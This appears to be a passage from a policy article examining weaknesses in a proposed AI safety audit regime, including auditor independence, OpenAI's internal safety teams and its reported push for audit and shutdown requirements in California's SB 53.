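The reported commitments also leave open who pays the auditors, what they may see and what they may publish. Each company is to hire its own auditor, so it will presumably choose and pay that auditor. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires safeguards. At an American listed company, independent directors must appoint the auditor, the auditor applies standards that the company did not write, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Safety audits might have none of these safeguards. If an auditor checks a company only against the company's own minimum standards, the company could pass easily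 when those standards are undemanding.

The requirement for an internal safety team may change little at companies that already have one. OpenAI could point to its existing safety staff or recreate something like the Preparedness team it closed in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The company might therefore try to count one of its four assessors as its auditor. That assessor would have better access than a newly hired firm might get, but a six-week study of one set of tests is much narrower than an audit of a company's safety.

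After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to add independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Such a law could specify what auditors must be able to see and require them to publish a summary. It would also apply to companies that never signed the accord.
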